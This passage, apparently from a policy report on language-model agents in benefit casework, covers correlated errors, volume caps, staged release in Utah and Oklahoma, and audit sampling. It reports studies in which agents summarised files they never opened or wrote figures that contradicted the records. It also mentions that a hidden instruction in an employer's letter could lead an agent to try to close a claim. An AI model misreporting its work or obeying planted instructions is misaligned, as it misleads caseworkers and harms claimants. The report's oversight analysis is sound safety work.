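| 0.01 | 5.0% | 197 |
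| 0.1 | 13.6% | 620 |

If errors are independent, about 95% of batches will have between 360 and 440 wrong cases. If the correlation between errors in any two cases is 0.01, a batch with 600 wrong cases would not be unusual. Yet an auditor comparing pairs of files would hardly notice this correlation, because when one file is wrong, the chance that the other is wrong rises only from 4% to 5%.

An occasional bad week is enough to produce a correlation of that size. An agent that gets 3% of cases wrong in four weeks out of five, and 8% in the fifth, has an average error rate of 4% and a correlation of about 0.01 between cases in the same week. A surge of scanned letters or a confusing new guidance note could cause the bad week. An agency with 10,000 cases a week would make about 300 wrong decisions in a normal week and 800 in a bad one.

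If errors are correlated, a larger caseload does not make the error rate more predictable. With 100,000 cases and independent errors, the standard deviation of the number of errors is about 62, or 0.06% of the cases. With a correlation of 0.01, it is about 1,960, or 2% of the cases, the same share as before. A language model's error rate settles into a predictable average as the caseload grows only if the correlation, *r*, is almost exactly zero.

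An agency cannot tell from the total number of errors whether they come from a flawed rule or occur independently. Suppose a rule engine wrongly refuses everyone who leaves the course field blank, and these people make up 4% of claimants. A batch of 10,000 would contain about 400 of them, and if they arrive at random, that number would vary by only about 20, as it would with independent errors.

If the same 10,000 people go through a monthly review for a year, the rule engine and the language model will each make about 4,800 wrong decisions. The rule engine will make all of them against the same 400 people, twelve times each. If the language model's errors were fully scattered, they would affect about 3,900 people, most of them only once. A fresh application would probably correct the error for any one of these people, but not for any of the rule engine's 400. However, the agency could find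 the 400 with a single database query, while finding the 3,900 would require rereading every file.

### What agents did with public-service files

No agency appears to have published a figure for *r*. The nearest evidence is in *Read and Ignore*, where Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) studied ten language models working as agents in simulated public services. They built four sets of files, for a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and a town's waterway monitoring. Each set held records with problems that an agent could find and check, such as a pending review or a gap in the data.

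Every model worked on every set 15 times under each of four prompts, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 steps. Three prompts were open-ended, such as "Do what you want," and the fourth asked for a short summary of the files. With the open-ended prompts, agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When asked for a summary, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only 50.0%.

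The second pair of figures is more worrying, because agencies will normally give an agent a definite task. In many runs the agent summarised records it had never opened. The prompt asked only for a summary of "the files in the directory", and an agent could arguably provide that by listing their names, so in some of these runs it may have done what was asked. Even so, a caseworker who had only the summary would have to work out that nobody had read the file.

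Some documents also gave budget figures or counts that contradicted those in the files. This happened in 1.4% of the open-ended runs, and nearly all of those runs came from Claude Sonnet 4, which did it in 13.3% of its runs. Kozachek and Srivastava then added 600 runs with the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing.", which is close to how a busy manager might write. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had replaced Sonnet 4, wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35% of its runs, and no other model did so. It also did the most work, tackling at least one of the planted problems in 87% of runs. Most of the other models wrote nothing, so a low error count can mean that an agent has not done the job.

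In Kozachek and Srivastava's tests, the kind of failure depended largely on the model, while how often it happened and in which run depended on wording and chance. When they ran one prompt and scenario a second time, nine of the ten models had the same most common outcome both times. They also reworded the open-ended prompts for two small models. Llama 3.1 8B wrote only generic filler under every wording, but the share of runs in which it wrote a file ranged from 30% to 100%. Qwen2.5 7B stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs on the college files under the original wording, 0% under one rewording and 100% under another. An agency that changes one sentence of its prompt could shift the error rate of its whole caseload at once.

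The panel consists mostly of small or older models, such as GPT-4.1-mini, and leaves out the strongest current ones. Newer models seem to read more. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna on simulated court, parliamentary and paper-review files. The models typically opened every file and differed mainly in how they weighed the material and passed it on, but each folder held only 5 to 13 files. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 had 240 mathematical proofs to review. It opened 87 of the files, disclosed in its report that it had not read the rest in full, and found two of three planted defects. That disclosure would help a caseworker a good deal, but the claimants with the thickest files would still face the highest risk.

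The scenarios in *Read and Ignore* also had no adversary, so its figures don't cover hidden instructions. An agency could afford to copy the method, since testing one model on one set of files cost about $3 and took roughly two hours. The files can be a redacted copy of a folder that staff already use.

### Running the same case several times

People who expect errors to average out have a good argument where the errors come from chance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error on a question into two parts:

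Error = bias² + variance

Bias here is the part of a model's error that stays the same when it answers a question again, and variance is the part that changes. Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. The longer a model reasoned, or the more steps it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held even when they compared long and short attempts at the same question. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but sometimes less consistent on the hardest ones.

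Casework agents take many steps, so these results support the view that their mistakes will often be erratic. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a science test and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so averaging four answers left a quarter of it, but bias did not change. To catch erratic mistakes, an agency could run each claim several times and send the ones with conflicting results to a person.

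This only works before the agent acts. Once it has emailed an employer or sent a debt notice, the agency cannot average that away.

An agent's errors can be correlated across files even when its answers on a single file vary from run to run. For example, an agent might misjudge claims with handwritten letters 20% of the time and all others 2% of the time. Any single handwritten claim could come out right on a second run, yet the errors would be concentrated in one group of people. An agent may also get the same file wrong on every run because of an odd phrase that appears in no other file, in which case the repeated error is isolated to that file.

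*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between set-ups rather than from noise between runs. Agencies should be careful if a supplier cites a high value as proof of consistency. Even if the figure is accurate, it shows that repeated runs give similar scores, not whether the same error affects a thousand claimants.

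### Whether a different model would catch the mistake

Repeating a case on the same model doesn't remove the errors it makes consistently, so an agency might ask a second model from another company. That helps only if the two models make errors on different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a harder set with more options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

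The result matters for model judges, which are language models that grade another system's output, because a judge that shares a mistake will mark it as correct. The result also seems to hold for law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting suppliers may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

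*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author with the 2025 study, challenges the way that study measured correlation. Two unrelated models will often fail together simply because some questions are hard. The 2026 paper therefore reanalysed the same two sets of questions with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty, and counted only the agreement that difficulty did not explain. Most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of language models it turned slightly negative.

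In their second experiment, however, Jo and colleagues fitted the method to OpenAI's models alone and found no apparent correlation, although those models probably share designs and training data. The correlation appeared when they added other companies' models. If every model in a sample fails the same question, the method classes the question as hard and does not count the failures as evidence of correlation. It is therefore least able to detect shared errors when they are most common in the sample. Jo and colleagues do not claim to know whether this explains the result for OpenAI's models.

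When two models fail on the same file, the second does not catch the first's mistake, so it makes little difference to the claimant whether the models share a quirk or the file is hard. The explanation matters more when an agency chooses a different kind of checker, since a person may find the same file easy. Forecasting offers a rough comparison between models and people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, while human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. The human range comes from earlier research, so question difficulty may explain part of the gap.

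Models also share a weakness in reading images. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), every model tested, including GPT-6 Astra, failed the same 37.2% of the text-recognition items. If one model misreads a badly photographed payslip, a second model may therefore be little help.

Even so, combining models can remove a lot of errors. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of the same program and ran them on a million test inputs. Many versions failed on the same inputs, often where the specification was hard or ambiguous. But when three versions voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131.

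In the Colombian test, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. This does not contradict the result from Ron and colleagues, who compared voting with the average program rather than the best one. Voting is therefore a sensible protection for an agency that does not know which model is best for its cases, but it may reduce accuracy for an agency that does, because weaker models can outvote the best one. Neither voting nor using the best model will do much about an ambiguous statute, which is where agencies most need a second opinion.

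### One model in many agencies

Economists and computer scientists call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many organisations rely on the same or similar models. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that each organisation can gain by adopting the most accurate tool while society does worse, because the organisations then make the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes later research that built on this, including a 2022 study by Bommasani and others that measured how often separate systems reject the same people.

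Kim and colleagues simulated the effect with real CVs. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If each firm had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the 20% were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so the simulation overstates the harm.

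Monoculture also has an offsetting advantage in hiring that it lacks in public services. Kim and colleagues cite other research arguing that it can help applicants on average, because firms fill about the same number of jobs and applicants with several offers can choose among them. Public benefits should go to everyone who qualifies, so wrongly refusing one eligible person does not help anyone else.

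If several agencies use the same model, it could also make the same error about a claimant in each programme. Suppose it misreads irregular earnings, such as a delivery driver's, as steady monthly income. The driver might lose food aid, health cover and help with heating from three agencies that each believe they decided independently. Human caseworkers can share errors too, as Michigan's investigators did when they followed the same logic trees as the software, but three caseworkers in three offices would be less likely to misread the same payslips in the same way. Each agency might find an ordinary 4% error rate in its own audit, even though all three had made errors about many of the same people.

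## Volume caps, staged release and limits on an agent's actions

An agency can use a volume cap without knowing why a system makes mistakes or how the mistakes are spread across cases. If the system decides at most *C* cases a day, and someone stops it *L* days after its first wrong decision, then:

Wrong decisions before the stop ≤ *C* × *L*

If a system is capped at 200 decisions a day and its errors take 30 days to detect, it can wrong at most 6,000 people, because it will have decided only 6,000 cases by then. If it gets 4% of those cases wrong, the expected number of people wronged is 240.

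### What the cap guarantees

The limit of 6,000 holds whether the errors come from a misread statute, a badly written prompt, a hidden instruction or chance, and however strongly they are correlated. The calculation doesn't depend on any of the four properties of rule engines, so the cap works unchanged for language-model agents. The worst case is also plausible. In Michigan, 85% of the fraud findings that the computer made alone were wrong, so a cap on those findings would have been close to the number of people harmed.

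The lag is likely to be longer with a language model. A rule engine that refuses everyone with an empty field soon produces many near-identical complaints. If a change of prompt raises a language model's error rate from 4% to 8%, the agency will get somewhat more appeals, on varied grounds, and staff may attribute the increase to chance for months. If the lag grows from 30 days to 120, the same cap allows 24,000 decisions, of which 1,920 would be wrong at the higher rate.

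A cap on decisions works best with an audit of a fixed number of files a day, because lowering the cap may not help if it also slows detection. Suppose an agency audits 2% of decisions and has to read 100 files before a fault becomes clear. It will have issued 5,000 decisions by then, whatever the cap. Cutting the cap from 200 a day to 100 only delays finding the fault from day 25 to day 50. If staff instead read a fixed ten files a day, they will reach 100 files in ten days. By then the system will have decided 2,000 cases under the higher cap and 1,000 under the lower one.

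A volume cap does not lower a steady error rate. If a system makes 200 decisions a day and 4% are wrong, eight people a day get a wrong decision, or 2,920 a year, and nobody will stop the system if the agency considers 4% normal. A lower cap would reduce wrong and correct decisions by the same proportion.

### What to count

Rule engines usually produce one result per case, so counting decisions is a fair measure of what they do. An agent may take a dozen actions on a single claim before it recommends anything. If it got stuck in a loop and emailed the warehouse worker's college 400 times, a cap on decisions would not stop it, because it would not have made a decision.

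The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* warns that a small mistake by an agent can grow into mass emails or bulk updates, and recommends rate limits. Its example is an agent that drafts replies to the public and routes their requests. The agency wants it only to draft, but the ticketing system automatically closes some requests after a reply or rerouting. During a surge, the agent triggers those closures and some people get incomplete service, so the agent is in effect refusing requests, which it was never assigned to do.

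An agency could deal with this by capping each type of action separately. For example, it might allow 200 recommendations and 300 emails a day, no more than three emails per claimant, and no closures.

The harm per case also varies. Michigan demanded $35,475 from Patti Jo Cahoo, including the penalty, while another claimant might lose a single week's payment. Under Robodebt, the unlawful debts averaged about A$4,100 a person, so 500 notices would have amounted to roughly A$2 million in wrongful demands. An agency that sends debt notices could cap the total sum it demands each week as well as the number of notices.

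Wrong refusals do more harm the longer they stand. In the worst case, a system with a cap of 200 a day that ran for 30 days before it was stopped would wrongly refuse 6,000 people. They would have gone without money for about 15 days on average, or 90,000 days in total. If stopping it took 60 days, 12,000 people would have waited an average of 30 days, or 360,000 days in total. Halving the time it takes to stop the system therefore cuts this harm by three quarters, while halving the cap cuts it only by half. For benefits that people live on from week to week, an agency with limited money should usually spend it on finding faults sooner.

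### Limiting the action space

An agent's action space is the list of tools, records and steps it may use. Canada's guide calls for "bounded autonomy", which means setting tight, explicit limits on an agent's data, tools, permissions and scope before it starts work. Agents should be read-only by default, able to view records and draft text. If a task requires sending or updating something, the agency should grant permission for that step alone. A person should confirm any action that changes a record, spends money or sends a message, unless its likely effect is demonstrably low and staff can trivially reverse it.

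These limits work well for language-model agents because ordinary software can enforce them with fixed rules. If a hidden line in an employer's letter leads the model to try to close a claim, the database will reject the change. An instruction in the prompt not to close claims is much weaker, since it works only if the model follows it. But the ticketing example shows that the agency has to do more than list the permitted actions. It also has to test what each one triggers in other systems.

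An agent with read-only access can still cause harm. The Home Office's summaries change nothing in an asylum claimant's record, but a summary that omits a threat to the claimant's life could lead an official to refuse the claim. Limits on an agent's actions don't affect the quality of its advice.

### Oklahoma's standard

The State of Oklahoma's *Use of AI Agents and Agentic Systems Standard*, which took effect on 30 July 2026, makes rules of this kind binding on state agencies. Before an agency deploys an agent, the state's chief information officer (CIO) must classify the agent by the highest level of autonomy it will have, and may not rely on the supplier's description. The table applies the six levels of autonomy to the warehouse worker's claim.

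| Level | What the agent may do | Example | Who must approve the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Observe | Search, summarise or analyse | Summarise the employer's reply | Business owner |
| 1. Recommend | Draft or propose next steps | Recommend accepting the course | Business owner |
| 2. Prepare | Set up an action for a person to approve | Fill in a payment form | Business and technical owners |
| 3. Execute | Carry out approved actions within set rules | Route the claim to an adjudicator | Both owners, an agency executive and the CIO |
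| 4. Orchestrate | Coordinate steps across several systems | Check wages, then book an interview | As for level 3 |
| 5. Delegate | Create or direct other agents | Assign the wage check to another agent | As for level 3 |

The business owner is the person or team responsible for the agent's purpose, and the technical owner is responsible for how it runs.

An authorised official also approves an "action authority envelope" for each agent. The envelope sets out the agent's level, the actions it may take, the systems and data it may use, any thresholds, and when it must refer a case to a person. The agent can then act within the envelope without seeking approval each time. An agency could include a volume cap among the thresholds, but the standard does not require one or specify a number.

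Agencies must classify every action in the envelope as reversible, conditionally reversible or irreversible. An action is irreversible if no documented procedure can fully undo its effects within a set period. An agent may take such an action only if a person approves it each time or the agency has tested a way to roll back or remedy the effects.

In casework, it is hard to decide which effects count when classing an action as reversible. In Michigan, refunds did not undo foreclosures. An agency might still class refusals as reversible because it can reverse one in its database in seconds and pay the arrears within days. An agency that wants the classes to protect claimants should classify actions by their effect on the person, which would make most refusals and debt notices irreversible.

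The standard requires human approval before an agent may affect anyone's eligibility for benefits, make a payment, change an official record or send a message on the state's behalf. This goes further than most sign-off rules elsewhere. The standard generally lets officials approve a type of action in advance, and it does not say outright that they must approve each eligibility decision separately. But it also bans agents from independently approving benefits or finalising legally significant decisions, so case-by-case approval is the more natural reading. Even then, it does not limit how many decisions one official may approve in a day, and without such a limit sign-off is not a dependable cap.

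Another provision requires an agency to get a new review before it changes an agent's model, supplier, data or tools. This helps keep audits up to date, provided the supplier tells the agency about the change. A further provision applies the lightest approval to levels 0 and 1, which would include tools that write asylum summaries and Nevada's draft appeal decisions. Those tools can affect a claimant's life as much as many level 3 agents, such as one that schedules meetings.

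### What a clean trial proves

Staged release is, in effect, a volume cap that starts at a few cases and rises as results come in.

For a rule engine, that evidence can be very strong. A tester can write a case for every branch of the rules and compare each result with the law. A branch that passes stays right until somebody changes the rules or the data. But the tester still needs to know the right answer, and income averaging got through both of its trials in Australia.

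A language model has no list of branches to work through, so an agency can only try a sample of cases and estimate from the results. Suppose the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An error rate that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time is hard to reconcile with a clean run, so setting this expression to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

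*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 250 cases without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. After 1,000, it could be 0.3%.

The same rule can help an agency decide how fast to expand. If a stage with no wrong decisions is followed by one four times as large, the agency should be prepared for up to about 12 wrong decisions, whether it goes from 250 cases to 1,000 or from 2,500 to 10,000. Australia went from 1,000 automated cases to a plan for 783,000 reviews in a year. A language-model agent that made the same jump after a trial with no wrong decisions could produce about 2,300 of them.

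Correlated errors weaken a clean run considerably. If errors within a week have a correlation of 0.01, as in the earlier example of an agent with one bad week in five, then 250 cases from a single week give only about as much information as 72 independent ones:

250 / (1 + 249 × 0.01) ≈ 72

The plausible error rate then rises from 1.2% to about 4%. Testing 1,000 cases in that week would hardly help, since they would provide only as much information as 91 independent cases. If the agency spread the same 1,000 cases over 20 weeks, they would be equivalent to about 670 independent cases, and finding no errors would lower the plausible error rate to roughly 0.45%. Spreading the cases out helps because a one-week trial has a four-in-five chance of missing the bad week, however many cases it includes.

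### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has put a staged release of this kind into a contract covering prescription renewals by a private company, Doctronic. The task is similar to an agency's benefit decisions in that an AI system checks a person's records and answers against written criteria, then approves the request or refers it to a human. Doctronic launched the service in January 2026. State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, and Utah agreed not to enforce some of its rules for a year.

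The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, sets out three phases for Doctronic's prescription-renewal system. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every renewal afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The system may renew only existing prescriptions for drugs on a fixed list, which excludes controlled substances, and it may not change a dose.

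Accounts differ on what the 250 refers to. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) agrees with the contract that it means the first 250 patients. Fortune (2026) reported that it means 250 renewals in each category of medicine, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives a similar account. The list covers 192 drugs in at least nine classes, from blood pressure to mental health. If 250 patients were spread evenly over nine classes, each class would have about 28, and 28 cases without an error would still allow for an error rate of up to about 10%. With 250 error-free cases in each class, that limit would be 1.2%. An agency testing an agent on several types of claim has the same choice between one pooled trial and a separate trial for each type, and a pooled trial will tell it little about the rare types.

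Counting requests can also overstate the amount of testing. Nonalgorithmic cites company data showing 2,317 refill requests between January and September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600.

Doctronic's contract lists measures for moving between phases, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce's letter to the state's medical board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), stated only that the company must show "consistent safety" before each new phase. A later agreement with Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, does set pass marks. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

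Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements in 250 in the first stage and nine in 1,000 in the second. At those limits, its true disagreement rate could be as high as about 3.6% in the first stage and 1.6% in the second. A system that disagreed with doctors 3% of the time would pass the first stage about one time in eight but would almost never pass the second.

Doctronic would have failed Legion's test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing doctors agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time. The company has publicly cited 97%, which would also be too low to pass.

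Slides from the State of Utah report that doctors agreed with Doctronic's system as often as they agreed with each other, and that the system was generally too cautious, so it was not necessarily wrong in 9% of cases. If two competent doctors agree only about nine times in ten, even an excellent system could not reach 98%. Before an agency sets a pass mark, it should have two caseworkers decide the same files independently to find out how much they disagree.

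The American College of Physicians argued in June 2026 that high agreement rates do not by themselves establish that a system is safe to use without a doctor, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. If the AI fails to ask about a symptom, a doctor who reviews only its record of the conversation may miss the symptom too, and the two would then agree.

A trial with ordinary users also reveals little about deliberate attacks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* records no serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months, but an outside team that tried to break the system found potential vulnerabilities. Someone who wants to exploit a benefits agent has good reason to wait until the agency raises the cap, so the agency needs to test for attacks separately.

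In some respects, the scheme has still worked as a staged release should. Eleven members of the medical board asked Utah to suspend the pilot in April 2026. The state refused, saying doctors were still approving every renewal, so the dispute took place before the AI had begun to act alone. The state also removed one drug from the list, which narrowed the range of actions open to the AI. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors were still reviewing all refills in July, though the company expected to move to full automation soon. By then the pilot had run for six months, far longer than 250 patients would be expected to take.

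In October, Utah approved three more health pilots that could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects companies to publish which phase a pilot has reached and when it changed phase (*Regulatory Relief Process*). Public agencies could easily do the same for their own agents.

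A draft state law of 24 November 2026 would tighten the definition of human review for clinical AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), "meaningful review" would not include checking a sample, checking after the output has reached the patient, or approval by a clinician who has too many outputs or too little time to judge each one. Systems that act without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's. A similar clause for caseworkers would supply what Oklahoma's standard lacks, though it would be easier to enforce if it included a number.

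### Do caps create backlogs?

The main drawback of a cap is that people may have to wait. Suppose an agency receives 300 claims a day, and staff decide 100 while a capped agent decides 200. If claims rise by 55%, to 465 a day, the queue will grow by 165 a day and reach nearly 5,000 within a month. Some of those people will run out of money while they wait, even though the agent could decide their claims and is idle for part of the day.

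Language models may make such surges more common, because they also help the public apply. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where officials or reputable outside sources attributed a rise in the number or complexity of requests to AI. For example, some German social courts largely blamed AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Nine of the 84 cases concerned benefits and social protection.

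The evidence does not show how much of the rise AI caused. Schmitz and colleagues included a case only if somebody had already blamed AI, and some of the increases began before the release of ChatGPT. They describe the effects so far as moderate, but requests became more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some letters to German courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. A cap on the number of cases would not account for the extra complexity, even though a language model is more likely to miss something in a long file.

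Governments can also respond by discouraging applications. In 17% of the cases they had added an obstacle, such as a fee or a block on some submissions, while in 25% they had introduced AI tools of their own. Schmitz and colleagues found that the obstacles are quick and usually effective, but deter poorer and more vulnerable people the most. If a strict cap on an agency's agent leads the agency to make applying harder, the cap could hurt the people it was meant to protect.

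The objection is strongest when an agency knows its agent's error rate. Suppose a wrongly refused claimant waits 100 days for a correction. With an error rate of 4%, deciding at once delays eligible claimants by an average of four days, while a queue might delay every one of them by 30. On these figures, deciding at once is better unless the error rate exceeds 30%. The real break-even point is lower, because many wrongly refused claimants never appeal and so never get a correction. Still, an agency with a well-tested agent would struggle to justify making thousands of people wait to guard against a 4% error rate.

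A cap is justified when the agency cannot yet rule out a very high error rate, as Michigan could not when it launched MiDAS. This applies to a new agent, and to an old one after a change of model or prompt. It can also apply during a surge in claims, because the new claims may differ from those used to test the agent. But managers will be under the most pressure to raise the cap during a surge. In the example above, raising it from 200 a day to 365 would clear the extra claims but increase the worst case over 30 days from 6,000 wrong decisions to almost 11,000.

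An agency can avoid much of this conflict by capping refusals more tightly than approvals. If the law allows it, the agent could approve straightforward claims as they arrive, while staff decide the claims it would refuse. Most eligible people would then get their money quickly, and a sudden fault would mainly cause overpayments. This would protect claimants only if the agency absorbed the cost of its own mistakes. Michigan and Australia both did their worst damage while trying to recover money they believed they had overpaid.

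## Sampled audits: how many cases to read and how to score them

A volume cap protects people only if somebody notices the errors, and an agency that relies on appeals to reveal them may wait years. Reading a random sample of decided cases is the most direct way to find them sooner.

### How many files to read

Solving the clean-trial formula, (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, for *n* gives the number of files that auditors must read at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong decision, when a share *p* of all decisions is wrong:

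*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The table assumes that an auditor takes an hour to decide each case afresh and works 37 hours a week.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Files to read | Time for one auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 74 | 2 weeks |
| 1% | 299 | 8 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 81 weeks |

The smallest federal sample of a state's unemployment decisions is 60 a quarter. A sample of that size has a 91% chance of including at least one error if 4% of decisions are wrong, but a 45% chance if 1% are wrong.

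These odds are the same for any kind of system, as long as auditors draw at random from all the cases in the period they are checking. If 400 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, a random file has a 4% chance of being one of them, whether a single bad rule caused all 400 or each has its own cause. Correlated errors do, however, make a one-week trial a poor guide to later weeks.

With a rule engine, one wrong file can lead the auditor to the faulty rule and so to all 400 people affected. If a language-model agent's errors are scattered, a wrong file reveals only one error. Reading 74 files would let the auditor estimate the agent's error rate, but it would turn up only about three of the 400 wrong decisions, and the rest would stand.

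When an audit finds an error, the auditor can sometimes learn more by changing the case and running it again. If the agent misjudged a claim with a handwritten letter, the auditor can type the letter out and run the claim several more times. If the agent usually gets the typed version right, the handwriting is a likely cause, and staff can pull other files with handwritten letters. Many of these experiments won't find a cause, though, because the original mistake happened by chance.

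Measuring an error rate takes more files than finding one error. A single wrong decision among 74 is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from almost zero to about 7%. Auditors need about 1,475 files to estimate a 4% error rate to within one percentage point. They need about 200 to detect a rise from 4% to 8%, and would still miss it one time in five. A contractual accuracy threshold like Nevada's 90% is also hard to check with a small sample, because 10 wrong decisions in 100 are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 82% to 95%.

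A simple random sample is also a slow way to find problems in small groups. Suppose claims with handwritten letters make up 5% of all claims, and an agent misjudges 20% of them. Reading 14 of these files would give a 95% chance of finding an error, but a random sample would need about 280 files to include 14 of them. Auditors can read far fewer files if they draw a separate sample from each group that might be at risk and weight the results afterwards.

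Denials need their own sample for the same reason. Magesh and colleagues cite a federal figure that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect. An audit of households that receive benefits would miss all of these errors.

### What to check in each file

An audit that checks only the decision can miss a faulty step that happened to produce the correct result. For example, an agent might accept a course because its name nearly matches one on the approved list, and the two happen to be the same course. The auditor will pass the file, and the agent may later accept a near match that is a different course.

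The Australian Government's technical standard for agents requires agencies to evaluate not only results but also whether an agent picks the right tool for a task, passes accurate details to that tool, and retrieves stored information correctly. On an unemployment claim, an auditor would check that the agent had looked up the right person's wages for the right months. The auditor should take this evidence from the log that ordinary software keeps of each database query and email, not from the agent's own account.

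Checking an agent's steps is slow. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had people answer 2,458 yes-or-no questions about research reports written by language models and logs of coding agents. This took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes a question, even though the researchers had already removed questions that were ambiguous or needed outside information. Two groups answered independently and agreed 90.4% of the time. An auditor might have ten such questions about a single claim, which would take about two hours at that rate, so an agency may have to check the steps in only some of the files it samples.

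Work that the agent left undone is the hardest to audit. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well people and language models spot different flaws in a chain of reasoning, and both found omissions the hardest. Unlike a contradiction or an invented fact, a missing step leaves nothing on the page for a reader to find. Auditors can spot omissions more easily if they list what a case requires before they look at what the agent did.

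The agency should also sample from the claims it received, not just the decisions it issued. If an agent requests more evidence and never returns to the file, there is no decision to sample, but the claimant still gets no money.

Rereading a case file, even a complete one, can't show that the agent should have asked another question. Chohlas-Wood's *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) describes how the official audit of SNAP payments deals with this. Each month states draw a random sample of households that receive benefits. Auditors re-examine each file, interview the household again and collect new information about its circumstances, which is expensive. They count a payment as an error if it differs from the correct amount by more than a set tolerance, which was $56 in the 2024 fiscal year.

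### Colorado's unemployment trial

Some casework has no single right answer to check against. For example, there are many reasonable ways to write follow-up questions to a claimant and an employer who disagree. Colorado's labour department tested a language-model tool for this task with the US Department of Labor and researchers at Stanford University. When they introduced the project, Zeichner, Perez and colleagues said they would use past claims in a closed system to experiment at low risk.

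One model in the tool read the claim and suggested topics to follow up, such as an accusation of falling asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chose among these or typed other instructions, and a second model drafted questions for the adjudicator to edit. Claimants' data could not leave the state's systems, so the researchers used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024 that anyone can download. They trained it further on 46,000 examples based on the work of experienced adjudicators. Their scoring method is more useful than their results, which are a poor guide to what such a tool could do now because current models are far more capable.

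Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, and each adjudicator switched conditions every week. They produced 788 drafts, slightly fewer than planned because one adjudicator was promoted partway through.

Six members of the department's quality team and senior management then made 1,598 comparisons. Each time, they saw two questionnaires for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one they would rather send to a real person. Some pairs included the questionnaire the department had originally sent, or an unedited draft from the model.

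Magesh and colleagues used rankings instead of scoring each questionnaire as right or wrong because they wanted to know whether the tool improved the questions, which requires a comparison. Ranking also let reviewers weigh different strengths, since one questionnaire could be more thorough and another clearer. The researchers didn't have to define good fact-finding themselves, and earlier research on grant applications suggested that ranking can be more reliable than rating against criteria.

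Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the department's original questionnaires in 54% of 90 comparisons and the originals in 31%, although a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. But they also preferred questionnaires written by adjudicators without the tool to the originals, by 56% to 26%. They found no clear difference in quality between questionnaires that adjudicators wrote with the tool and those written without it. The tool saved four seconds per draft on average, which could easily be chance, and made questionnaires slightly longer.

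If Colorado had compared the tool only with its old files, it would have concluded that the tool improved the work. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the adjudicators in the trial may have been more skilled than average, had no backlog, or taken more care because they knew they were in a trial. Any of these would make the old files an unfair comparison. An agency comparing its agent with its staff should have staff decide some of the same cases under the same conditions, then have reviewers score both sets blind.

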